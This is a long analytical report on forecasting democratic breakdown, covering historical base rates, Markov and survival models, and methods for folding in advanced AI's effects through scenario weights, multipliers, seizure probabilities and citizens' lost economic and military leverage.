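| This year | Full democracy next year | Partial democracy next year | Autocracy next year |
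|---|---|---|---|
| Full democracy | 98% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Partial democracy | 3% | 92% | 5% |
| Autocracy | 0.5% | 1.5% | 98% |

A full democracy can become an autocracy within two years in three ways. It can fall in the first year (0.2 percent), stay a full democracy and fall in the second (0.98 × 0.2, or 0.196 percent), or slip to partial democracy and then fall (0.018 × 5, or 0.09 percent). The total is about 0.49 percent, a little more than twice the one-year risk, because the route through partial democracy takes two years and so adds nothing to the one-year figure.

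In *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, Klimm (2022) built a matrix of this kind with 21 rows and 21 columns, one for each Polity score from -10 to +10, using data on 195 countries from 1800 to 2018. To estimate the probability of moving from one score to another, he counted how often countries had made that move and divided by the number of times they had started from the first score. He added a small constant to every count so that moves no country had made would still get a small probability. He then simulated 100,000 countries that started at +10, and half of them fell below zero at least once within 244 years.

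At a constant annual risk, a median of 244 years is equivalent to about 0.28 percent a year, or 4 percent over 15 years. The risk in the first 15 years is probably somewhat lower, since some countries take time to fall through the middle of the scale. But Klimm's threshold lowers the estimate, because the simulation counts a country that drops from +10 to +3 as surviving, even though it is below the usual +6 cutoff for a democracy.

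The model's main assumption is that only a country's present score matters. This implies that a country that reached +10 last year faces the same risk as one that has been there for a century, and that a country that has just dropped from +10 to +8 has the same prospects as one that has just climbed from +5 to +8. Klimm tested whether including earlier years, up to seven in total, improved the model and found that it did not. This is limited evidence for the assumption, because a model that uses two years of scores needs 441 rows instead of 21, most with very little data, so a criterion that penalises complexity will tend to favour the simple version. Seven years is also too short to reveal an advantage that builds up over several decades, such as the one Treisman found for experienced democracies.

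Other evidence also suggests that full democracies are unusually stable. *Unraveling 20th-century political regime dynamics using the physics of diffusion* (Pirker-Díaz, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) used 25 V-Dem indicators to measure how far countries drifted from where they had started between 1900 and 2021. Full democracies drifted least, and regimes between democracy and autocracy were less stable. Drift in full democracies also grew more slowly over time than it would if each year's change were independent of the last. This may reflect the memory that Klimm's model leaves out, but a ceiling on the scores could produce the same result.

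Klimm also leaves out income and treats countries as independent of one another. His figure is therefore an average over all the full democracies of two centuries, including some much poorer than any rich democracy today. Including those poorer democracies would make 0.28 percent too high for the United States, while the low threshold makes it too low, and there is no good reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

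### Fragile and secure democracies

Both methods so far can mislead when a group contains two kinds of country. In 2008, the political scientist Milan Svolik proposed a model in which some democracies are consolidated and will not revert to autocracy, while others are still at risk. A democracy that has lasted 30 years may be consolidated or may have been lucky, and nobody can observe which directly, so the model estimates the share of each kind from how long democracies have survived.

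Suppose half of all new democracies are consolidated, with no risk of breakdown, and the other half have a 4 percent annual risk. The average risk in the first year is 2 percent. After 20 years, more than half of the fragile democracies have broken down, so the average risk among the survivors is about 1.2 percent. After 50 years it is below 0.5 percent. The average falls because fragile democracies drop out of the group, even though no country has become safer.

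The real data do show the risk falling as democracies age. Treisman cites a later study by Svolik (2015) in which the odds of survival improve dramatically after about 20 years. By Treisman's own count, 65 percent of breakdowns on the V-Dem measure, and 73 percent on the Polity measure, happened in countries that had been democratic for less than 20 years and had incomes below $10,000. But old democracies have also fallen, including, depending on the measure, India's in 2019 after 43 years and Venezuela's in 2008 after 51. The risk may fall because experience makes a democracy stronger, in which case a long record protects it. But if the risk falls only because fragile democracies have dropped out, a long record is just evidence that the country is probably one of the secure ones, and signs of trouble should make the forecaster reconsider.

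Boese and colleagues divided the problem differently, into the risk that a decline begins and the risk that it ends in breakdown:

annual risk of breakdown ≈ annual risk that a decline begins × probability that it ends in breakdown

About 80 percent of declines in the data ended in breakdown, so an annual breakdown risk of 1 percent would mean that about 1.25 percent of healthy democracies start to decline each year.

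For a country already in decline, the first term drops out, and the forecast can change greatly. Treisman's V-Dem figure for the United States gives about a 1 percent chance of breakdown over 15 years. If the recent American decline is the kind that Boese and colleagues counted, their figure suggests an 80 percent chance of breakdown before the decline ends. Neither number is right for the United States. Treisman's estimate predates the sharp fall of 2025. The 80 percent figure leaves out small declines and comes from countries that, judging by Treisman's breakdown data, were mostly younger and poorer. A sensible forecast lies between the two, but the gap is so wide that the forecaster has to decide how much wealth and age still protect a democracy once a decline is under way. Boese and colleagues' 36 breakdowns include too few rich, old democracies to settle that.

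### Five thousand years of states

Garfinkel started much further back, with the first states about five thousand years ago. Almost all states were dictatorships until democracy began to spread about two hundred years ago, and trends of that length have reversed before, including the spread of democracy in ancient Greece. He combined this history with his argument about automation and estimated a roughly four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now, provided that people still exist and still make some of the important political decisions. He did not claim that the estimate was rigorous.

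One reader of the essay objected that the answer depends on the comparison class. Democracies are rare among all the states in history, which makes their future look poor. But democracy is also a social trend that has lasted two centuries, and some trends that reached that age, such as Christianity, Islam and the state itself, have lasted much longer. Nobody has counted how many two-century trends later reversed, so the reader suggested staying closer to 50 percent until someone does. Garfinkel agreed that a database of such trends would help.

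The objection is a good one, but it matters less for a 15-year forecast than it may seem. If we treat the decline of democracy as a single event with a constant annual risk, a four in five chance over a thousand years implies a risk of 0.16 percent a year, or 2.4 percent over 15 years. A 50 percent chance implies 0.07 percent a year, or 1 percent over 15 years. This calculation is crude, because Garfinkel was forecasting the share of people living in democracies at a distant date, and democracy could disappear and return several times before then. His argument is more useful as a warning about the other methods, because nearly all their data come from the two centuries in which democracy was spreading. Klimm accepts that this probably makes his own estimates too favourable to democracy.

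### Waves of breakdown and the recent decline

Democracies have tended to fall in groups. Treisman's list of democracies that broke down through invasion includes Belgium, Denmark, France, Luxembourg and Norway, all in 1940. Researchers often blame the Great Depression for the failures of the 1930s. Coups, foreign pressure and the example of neighbouring countries can also spread instability across borders.

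Another cause is the mix of countries that are democratic at the time. When democracy spreads quickly, some poor and unstable countries become democracies, and many later return to authoritarian rule. Among countries classed as democracies on the Polity measure, median income fell from around $20,000 in 1981 to under $10,000 in 1994. Treisman argues that some backsliding was bound to follow. If he is right, a wave of breakdowns among new democracies is weak evidence about the risk in old ones.

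Some apparent waves of breakdown come from new countries that start out as dictatorships. Przeworski and Limongi found that this largely explains why the share of the world's states that were democracies fell in the 1960s. But the number of democracies also fell among the 73 countries that had been independent since 1950, from 39 in 1960 to 31 in 1968. It was back to 39 by 1984 and reached 48 by 1990.

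A record with no democratic breakdowns is weaker evidence of safety when breakdowns come in waves. The 1,500 country-years in the earlier example could be 50 countries over the same 30 years. If a worldwide crisis that threatens old democracies has a 2 percent chance of starting in any year, there is a 55 percent chance that none would start in those 30 years. All 50 countries would then look safe, but the forecaster would have learned almost nothing about how they would cope with such a crisis.

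The recent decline in rich democracies changes the inputs to estimates based on older data. In Treisman's V-Dem model, which uses a country's previous score on the electoral democracy index, each fall of 0.1 in that score multiplies the estimated annual risk by about 3.6. A fall of 0.1 would raise the American estimate from 0.07 percent to about 0.26 percent, and a fall of 0.2 would raise it to about 0.9 percent. Part of this effect is mechanical, since a country with a lower score is closer to the threshold.

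Second, the decline may mean that the old relationships no longer hold. In his Good Authority article, Treisman wrote that no democracy had ever failed with an income above $22,000. By the 2021 draft, the limit had risen to about $26,000 because V-Dem and Freedom House had both downgraded Hungary in 2018. When he fitted a simple model to data up to 1999, using only income and state capacity, it predicted 19 breakdowns on the V-Dem measure between 2000 and 2018, but there were 40. The same approach came close on the other three measures, and a version with more predictors gave 46 for V-Dem. But the simple model was far off on the measure that this report's American question would use, and a forecaster in 1999 would not have known which version to trust.

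### Choosing a starting value

The estimates look like this over 15 years if each annual risk stays constant:

| Estimate | Annual risk | Risk over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Treisman, United States in 2016 (Polity) | under 0.033% | under 0.5% |
| Treisman, United States, later draft (V-Dem) | 0.07% | 1% |
| No failures in 1,500 country-years, upper limit | 0.2% | 3% |
| Klimm, any full democracy | 0.28% | 4% |
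| Przeworski and Limongi, income above $4,000 | 0.42% | 6% |
| Skeptonomics, democracies over 50 years old | 0.2% to 1% | 3% to 14% |
| Przeworski and Limongi, all democracies | 2.4% | 31% |

Klimm's 4 percent is eight times Treisman's 0.5 percent, although both used Polity data. Treisman accounts for the United States' wealth and long history, while Klimm accounts only for its current score. Treisman's approach is better in principle, since both advantages appear repeatedly in the data. But his very low figures depend on the fitted curve being right for a kind of country that has almost never failed, and the record is too short to confirm a risk much below 0.2 percent.

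For a rich, long-established democracy that is not in decline, a reasonable starting value for the risk of breakdown is about 0.3 percent a year, with a range from 0.1 to 1 percent. Over 15 years, that gives a 4 percent chance of breakdown, with a range from 1.5 to 14 percent. These figures are judgments, and someone who trusts the regressions more could defend a lower one. For an average democracy, the starting value should be much higher, at about 2 percent a year, based on the 40 breakdowns on the V-Dem measure between 2000 and 2018 among roughly 95 democracies at a time.

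The United States is rich and long-established, but its democracy is in decline, so 0.3 percent is too low. If its score on the electoral index had fallen by 0.1, Treisman's coefficient would raise the starting value to about 1.1 percent a year, or 15 percent over 15 years, before any allowance for AI.

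## How to add advanced AI to the estimate

No democracy has yet had AI that can do most human work, so researchers can't estimate its effect on democratic breakdown by comparing countries, as they can for income. Weaker AI exists, but it reached most democracies within a few years, which leaves few countries without it for comparison.

A single estimate of how a condition affects democracy can mislead, even when there is plenty of data. In *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data*, Coppedge, Zaytsev and Kuskova (2026) re-estimated a model of democratization on 113 countries, letting the strength of each relationship vary. They found no direct effect of income per person on democracy with a standard linear model, but with the flexible model they found one whose direction changed with the country's level of development. They caution that their method shows what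 helps to predict democracy, which may differ from what causes it. If AI's effects vary in the same way, it could weaken one democracy and strengthen another.

The forecaster therefore has to choose a model first and then find a value for each part of it.

### Multiplying the existing risk

The simplest model multiplies the annual risk by a factor. If the risk is 0.3 percent a year and AI doubles it, the new risk is 0.6 percent. This model needs only a base rate and a factor, and surveys can suggest the factor. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1 percent if AI progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid, a factor of five. The estimates for 2030 were 0.08 and 1 percent, a factor of more than twelve, so a factor taken from one period may not fit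 another.

The factor for advanced AI should multiply the annual risk, not the 15-year total. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the 15-year risk is 26 percent, and multiplying that by five gives 130 percent, which is impossible. Multiplying the annual risk by five gives 10 percent a year, or 79 percent over 15 years.

Multipliers work well for pressures that make familiar kinds of breakdown more likely, such as unemployment or distrust, but badly if AI creates a new way for democracies to break down. Treisman's Polity estimate for the United States was 0.04 percent a year, so even a tenfold multiplier gives only about 6 percent over 15 years. That could be too low, because the wealth and long experience of democracy that keep the estimate low might offer little protection against a small group whose AI systems can replace soldiers and officials.

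Several multipliers are hard to combine because the pressures they represent may overlap. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes seven ways AI could weaken democratic institutions, including a flood of AI-written submissions that public agencies cannot process and a concentration of power that affects every stage of government. If two such pressures each double the risk, together they quadruple it only if they act independently. The combined factor is smaller if they are partly the same pressure, and larger if each makes the other worse.

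### Dividing the future into scenarios

A scenario model uses the calculation for combining conditional forecasts:

P(breakdown) = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × P(breakdown given scenario)

The scenarios must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. A forecaster who considers only very slow and very rapid progress has left out everything in between. The forecaster also needs another model to estimate the probability of breakdown within each scenario.

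People often read conditional forecasts as causal, a problem that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses, but causes other than AI may explain part of the gap between scenarios. These other causes don't distort the overall probability of breakdown, which depends only on how often each scenario and breakdown occur together, but they matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether slowing AI down would protect democracy.

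The same article reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. AI systems therefore can't yet be relied on to supply the missing probabilities.

### Multiplying a chain of steps

A chain estimate multiplies the probabilities of the steps that must all happen for an event to occur. Tom Davidson's estimate of the risk that someone uses AI to seize power has only two steps, but many chains are longer. Suppose a seizure requires a leader who wants to stay in power illegally, AI that can replace the people who would refuse to help, control of that AI, and courts and an army that fail to stop the attempt. If each step has a 20 percent chance, the product is 0.16 percent.

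That calculation treats the steps as independent, which they probably aren't. A leader who controls such AI has more reason to try, and is harder to stop. If the first step has a 20 percent chance and each later step has a 60 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the result is 4.3 percent, 27 times the earlier result.

The other common error is to leave out alternative routes. A general or a company executive might seize power without the elected leader's involvement. Three independent routes with a 4.3 percent chance each would give a total of about 12 percent. An estimate based on one long, detailed chain can look careful and still be far too low, because each added step reduces the product and the other routes are left out.

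### Scoring countries on an index

A pilot index from 2026 scores 27 countries on how well protected they are against backsliding that AI makes worse. It covers five drivers: economic inequality, the information environment, splits within the elite, the state's capacity to regulate, and polarization. The index puts 117 indicators, 29 of them about AI, on a common scale and averages them. Denmark came first with 86.2, China came last with 28.6, and the top ten were all liberal democracies.

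The ranking changed little under most of the alternative choices the researchers tested, but it did change with the type of average. New Zealand ranks 10th with an arithmetic average and 19th with a geometric one, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root. A geometric average penalises a single weak score more heavily, and New Zealand dropped because of its relatively weak score on polarization. For example, a country that scores 90 on four drivers and 20 on the fifth has an arithmetic average of 76 and a geometric average of about 67. A country that scores 72 on all five has an average of 72 either way, so the two countries swap places. The choice of average depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, which the data cannot yet show.

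The index ranks countries but doesn't give a probability of breakdown. To convert a score of 76 into an annual risk, researchers would have to compare past scores with past breakdowns, and there are no breakdowns under advanced AI to compare. Most of the indicators measure the general health of a democracy, so a forecaster who multiplied the base rate by a number derived from the index would count the same strengths twice. The pilot also leaves out AI use within the executive branch, which could make it easier to seize power. The index is more useful for deciding which countries should have a higher or lower multiplier than average.

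### The recommended formula

The best choice is to combine three of these models. The estimate starts with scenarios for how far AI advances, because almost every effect of AI depends on that. Within each scenario, multipliers represent the slow pressures, and a separate one-off probability represents a sudden seizure of power. A chain of steps can help set that probability.

P(breakdown) = Σₛ wₛ × [1 − (1 − qₛ) × Πₜ (1 − hₜ × Lₛₜ × Iₛₜ)]

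| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | An AI scenario, such as slow or rapid progress |
| t | A year in the forecast period |
| wₛ | The probability of scenario s; the weights add up to 1 |
| hₜ | The annual risk in year t without advanced AI |
| Lₛₜ | The multiplier for citizens' loss of economic and military leverage |
| Iₛₜ | The multiplier for changes in information and persuasion |
| qₛ | The probability that someone uses AI to seize power at any time in the period |

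Π multiplies the yearly terms, which gives the chance of surviving the slow pressures. Multiplying this by 1 − qₛ gives the chance that the country also avoids a seizure. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the risk of breakdown in that scenario, and Σ adds up the risks from all the scenarios, each multiplied by its scenario's weight.

Averaging each input across the scenarios before combining them would give the wrong answer. Suppose both multipliers are 1 under slow progress and 3 under rapid progress, and the scenarios are equally likely. Each multiplier averages 2, which suggests a combined factor of 4. The true average is 5, because the combined factor is 1 under slow progress and 9 under rapid progress.

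Ordinary coups are already in the base rate, so qₛ should include only seizures that AI makes possible. The formula treats seizure and slow erosion as independent within a scenario, but a country with weakened courts is probably easier to seize, so it should have a higher qₛ.

The base rate comes from history and the weights come from forecasts of AI progress. That leaves a multiplier for lost leverage, a multiplier for information effects, a seizure probability and a recovery rate, r. The recovery rate doesn't affect a question about the first breakdown. If the question is whether the country will be a democracy in 2041, the forecaster updates the probability each year:

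Dₜ = Dₜ₋₁ × (1 − aₜ) + (1 − Dₜ₋₁) × r

Here Dₜ is the probability that the country is a democracy at the end of year t, and aₜ is the total risk of breakdown in that year, including a share of the seizure risk.

Any of the multipliers could be below 1, meaning that AI protects democracy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the median respondent in every group expected American growth of 2.5 percent a year, while experts expected around 4 percent if AI progress was rapid. In Treisman's Polity model, each extra percentage point of growth is associated with about 8 percent lower risk, so 1.5 extra points would give a multiplier of about 0.88. But the same experts expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050 under rapid progress, which could raise the risk. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who focus on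 harm, accept that easier communication and coordination may also make new kinds of democratic institution possible.

### What slow and rapid progress mean

Karger and colleagues define three levels of AI capability by 2030. If progress is slow, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. If it is moderate, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take that person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. If it is rapid, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, cuts years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

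These definitions describe what AI can do, whether or not people have adopted it. A capability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a human. Respondents chose the closest match, so "rapid" also includes AI far beyond the description, and "slow" includes a complete stall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats a stall as one of four plausible kinds of scenario for 2030. In its stall scenario, AI can do tasks that take people hours, but recent models can already do longer tasks than that on METR's tests.

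### Setting the weights

Surveys offer starting probabilities for how fast AI will progress. The average economist in Karger and colleagues' survey gave a 61.4 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress, which leaves 38.6 percent for slow. *Introducing LEAP*, a 2025 summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, gives 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow, but these are forecasts of the share of panelists who would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The 23 percent is only a rough guide to the probability of rapid progress, because someone who was sure that 23 percent of panelists would choose "rapid" might think it almost impossible that most would.

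Most forecasts from late 2026 give earlier dates. After METR reported that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration as large as the one they inferred from METR's report. Their revision relies heavily on that one report, and Anthropic redacted its most important data.

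In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi thought the 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher was slightly less likely than not. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. The magazine calls the view that an overthrow could happen that soon an outlier, even among the people most worried about AI.

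Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, cut his estimate of the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI, or roughly human-level AI) from 3–5 years to 2–3. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* also reports that he has admitted using some urgent language to get governments' attention. His co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent, according to Inc. Russia.

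The slowest forecasts come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey conducted in April and May 2026, before METR's report. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If they did, the expert put the chance of that happening by 2039 at 25 percent, and by 2050 at 50 percent. Multiplying 80 percent by 25 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039. To count as AGI, AI had to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Definitions vary so much that 22 percent of 103 AI researchers in an October survey said AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. More than half of those surveyed thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

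Recent track records are a reason to give less weight to forecasts of slow AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts also expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders expected slightly faster progress. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly right.

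The weights also have to allow for a deliberate slowdown, which Lifland and colleagues assume won't happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system by 2030. A company could keep developing a model it can't release, so a slowdown in development is less likely than a restriction on release. For example, a slowdown might have a 30 percent chance, and rapid progress by 2030 might have a 45 percent chance without a slowdown and a 10 percent chance with one. The weight for rapid progress would then be 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 10, or about 35 percent.

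As of late 2026, 45 percent is a reasonable probability for the rapid scenario, with a range from 20 to 60 percent. This is a judgment, set well above the 2025 survey figure because of newer evidence but below the fastest forecasts because the scenario also requires capable robots and human-level cost and reliability. The remaining probability can go to a single slower scenario that combines slow and moderate progress, since people would still do much of the work in both. For a question that ends in 2041, the multipliers in the slower scenario should rise in later years, because rapid progress could still arrive in the 2030s.

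The range should be wide because experts disagree with one another and are unsure of their own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for roughly half of the variation each, so one expert's range would miss much of the spread. Better weights would still leave a large disagreement. Karger and colleagues found that experts differed over long-run economic outcomes mainly because they disagreed about the effects of highly capable AI, and less because of its pace. If the same is true of democracy, the multipliers and the seizure probability matter more than the weights.

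### Why speed matters as well as level

Two worlds with equally capable AI in 2041 could face very different risks if AI had improved faster in one than in the other. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on catastrophes, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. Similarly, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that democratic institutions struggle when AI increases the volume and speed of public input faster than they can adjust. If AI went from capable assistant to better than any human within two years, American voters might not have a presidential election during that time.

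Slow and sudden AI progress each carry a risk. If AI takes over work gradually from 2028, a democracy spends more years under pressure than if the same change happens suddenly in 2040. But a sudden jump may give whoever has the best AI a larger lead over everyone else, which would raise the seizure probability.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that someone can expect powerful AI soon and still expect it to spread slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50 percent chance that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90 percent of knowledge jobs and AI doing half of them. If such AI arrived in 2030 and took ten years to spread, citizens might keep most of their economic leverage until the late 2030s. A seizure of power could happen sooner, because it would need only a few people with access to the AI. The leverage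 multiplier should therefore depend on how widely AI has been adopted, and the seizure probability on what the most advanced systems can do.

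## How to set the risk from citizens' loss of economic and military leverage

The leverage multiplier, L, represents how the risk of breakdown changes when a country's leaders and richest people need fewer of its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. No one has measured it. Theories of how democracy arose suggest L could be large, but the closest historical comparison, with countries that depend on oil income, suggests it may be small for existing democracies.

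### The argument step by step

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use a game between a rich elite and a poor majority to explain why powerful people would share power. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a defence of markets and democracy, summarises the game. At first the rich decide how much tax to pay. The poor can revolt, which may win them control of taxes but destroys much of the country's wealth. When a revolt looks likely, the rich promise to pay more tax because they would rather do that than fight. But the poor know that the threat will fade and that the rich could then stop paying, so they reject the promise and revolt anyway. Extending the vote solves this problem because the median voter then sets taxes, and the rich can take the vote back only with broad consent or through a coup.

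Boix's version, which von Knebel reports, focuses on how much the rich stand to lose from democracy. When the gap between rich and poor is small, the majority has less reason to demand high taxes. Owners who can move their wealth abroad are also harder to tax, so they have less to fear from elections. Oil fields can't be moved, which may help explain why the Gulf monarchies grew rich without becoming democracies.

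In both versions, democracy is secure when elites lose less from it than they would from ending it. Citizens increase the loss from ending it because they can strike, withhold taxes, refuse to fight or revolt. In an invented example, the elite loses 20 units of wealth to taxes under democracy and would lose 60 by ending it. If AI concentrates wealth, the loss to taxes might rise to 40, because voters would want more redistribution. If AI also replaces workers and soldiers, the loss from ending democracy might fall to 30, and the elite would then gain by ending it. Even then, the elite might not act, because its members would also have to agree with one another and accept the risk of failure.

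*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to the state as a whole. Governments rely on citizens to run the economy, pay taxes, staff the administration and serve in the army, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. As AI takes over this work, governments have less reason to educate people, respond to them or tolerate their protests. This could happen without anyone planning to seize power, and elections could continue while mattering less. The forum post *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* treats governments' declining dependence on citizens as a more fundamental threat than deepfakes and disinformation.

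Neither von Knebel nor Kulveit and colleagues estimate a probability. Von Knebel's review adds no new data, and Kulveit and colleagues make a conceptual argument, so the forecaster has to check how much evidence supports each part.

### Whether elites shared power because they needed citizens

Acemoglu and Robinson cite cases from Britain, France, Germany and Sweden as evidence that elites feared revolt. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform, reportedly said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of modern democracy, noting that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libya had 15.5 guns for every 100 people in 2007, but its rebels needed NATO air power to remove Gaddafi. Gun ownership is a poor test, though, because a general strike can threaten a government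 without guns. The European cases make the theory plausible, but they don't show how much safer a democracy is when its elite fears revolt.

The evidence that elites needed educated workers is also weak. Democracy spread in Britain and the United States as industry came to depend on schooling, but von Knebel notes that public education took decades to produce benefits, and that any one factory owner gained little from it. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where democracy came about two generations after autocratic governments invested in education. Education may have led to democracy there because citizens demanded more, whether or not their rulers needed them.

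The link between armies and the vote is more direct, because most European countries passed universal suffrage laws around major wars. Von Knebel claims that leaders found it easier to raise large armies when they extended political rights, citing Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), a study mainly about how technology changed the size of armies. The vote was a credible reward for service because a government could not easily withdraw it after the war. But wars also discredit governments and raise taxes, so the timing alone does not show that the need for soldiers led governments to extend the vote.

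Mass armies may have helped citizens win the vote, but citizens kept it after conscription ended. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither restricted the vote as a result. Both countries' armed forces still consisted of people who could refuse an illegal order. Automated forces would remove that protection, but their main effect belongs in the seizure probability. Von Knebel doesn't expect drones to replace all military personnel in the near term, so the military part of L should be small for a forecast that ends in 2041.

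### What happens in countries that live on oil

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and has little need to tax its citizens. A country whose government was funded mainly by AI profits might resemble one. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Those that exported more oil were more authoritarian, and the pattern also held outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities did not. Ross found at least some support for three explanations: oil money lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for stronger security forces, and growth based on oil doesn't bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy.

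Comparing countries with each other can mislead, because something else in a country's history might explain both its reliance on oil and its lack of democracy. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) instead compared countries with themselves over time, using data going back to 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on natural resources, higher resource income tended to coincide with weaker democracy in eight and stronger democracy in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. Regressions on up to 163 countries also gave no sign that resources harmed democracy.

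Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and reached a different conclusion. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person, in 2007 dollars, before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the long record could not have shown an effect. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate the governments' share of profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent in 1974.

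Andersen and Ross therefore allowed for a change in the effect of oil around 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democracies more than twice as often as the producers, or five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers. They also found a flaw in the country-by-country comparisons. Many oil states had become more democratic since the 1970s, but countries without oil had done so much faster, so oil could still have held the producers back.

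The size of the estimated effect depends on when Andersen and Ross date the change. When they date it to 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. When they date it to 1984, the drop was 4.7 points. Their argument is still the stronger one, because government oil revenue could hardly have affected politics before governments had much of it. A later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable.

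### Oil in established democracies

These results mostly concern autocracies that fail to become democratic, whereas L concerns democracies that break down. In a footnote, Andersen and Ross report that other studies find no average effect of oil on existing democracies. Norway was a long-established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remains one. Venezuela is a counterexample, since its long-lived democracy broke down. Von Knebel also cites research finding that oil-based economies were more likely to return to authoritarian rule. But the average across many countries is better evidence than either Norway or Venezuela alone, and it suggests that L would be close to 1 if AI changed only where governments got their money. The stronger results for autocracies are more relevant to the recovery rate.

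Goldstein and Salib think even the comparison with rentier states is mistaken. Hazem Beblawi, who helped develop the idea, applied it to states that live on income from abroad and need only a few people to collect it. He wrote that domestic income, even if large, was not enough to make a state a rentier state. Goldstein and Salib argue that if citizens own the AI systems, the government depends on those citizens for tax, much as it now depends on workers.

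That reply gets weaker as AI ownership becomes more concentrated. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) gives American Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for ownership of public company shares. A coefficient of 0 means that everyone has the same amount, and 1 means that one person has everything. If AI ownership is at least as concentrated as share ownership, the government would need the cooperation of only a small, very rich group. In countries without major AI companies, many of the owners would be foreigners.

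Norway is also an incomplete test because oil did not replace its workers. The government could have managed with less tax from them, but the rest of the economy still needed their labour. If AI could do nearly all work, citizens would lose both kinds of leverage at once. No established democracy has gone through that, which is the best reason for setting L above 1 despite the reassuring average.

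### How quickly the leverage could disappear

Taxes on employment made up just over 67 percent of American government revenue in 2024 and 46 percent of British revenue, according to Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*. A formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, which Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use in their case for taxing AI, gives the most that a government could raise by taxing labour:

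maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. The labour share, 1 − α, has been around 60 percent in the United States for more than a century. If ε is 0.5, an illustrative value, taxes on labour could raise at most 46 percent of GDP. If AI reduced the labour share to 10 percent, that maximum would fall below 10 percent of GDP, and the government would have to raise most of its money from other sources.

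Such a fall would require AI that replaces people almost everywhere. In Growiec and colleagues' model, labour keeps a stable share of income while AI remains a tool that people use, and loses nearly all of it once AI can do every essential task. The experts in Karger and colleagues' survey expected most American adults to remain in the labour force in 2050, even if AI progressed rapidly. If they are right, most citizens will still have much of their economic leverage when the forecast period ends.

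### Job losses and votes before then

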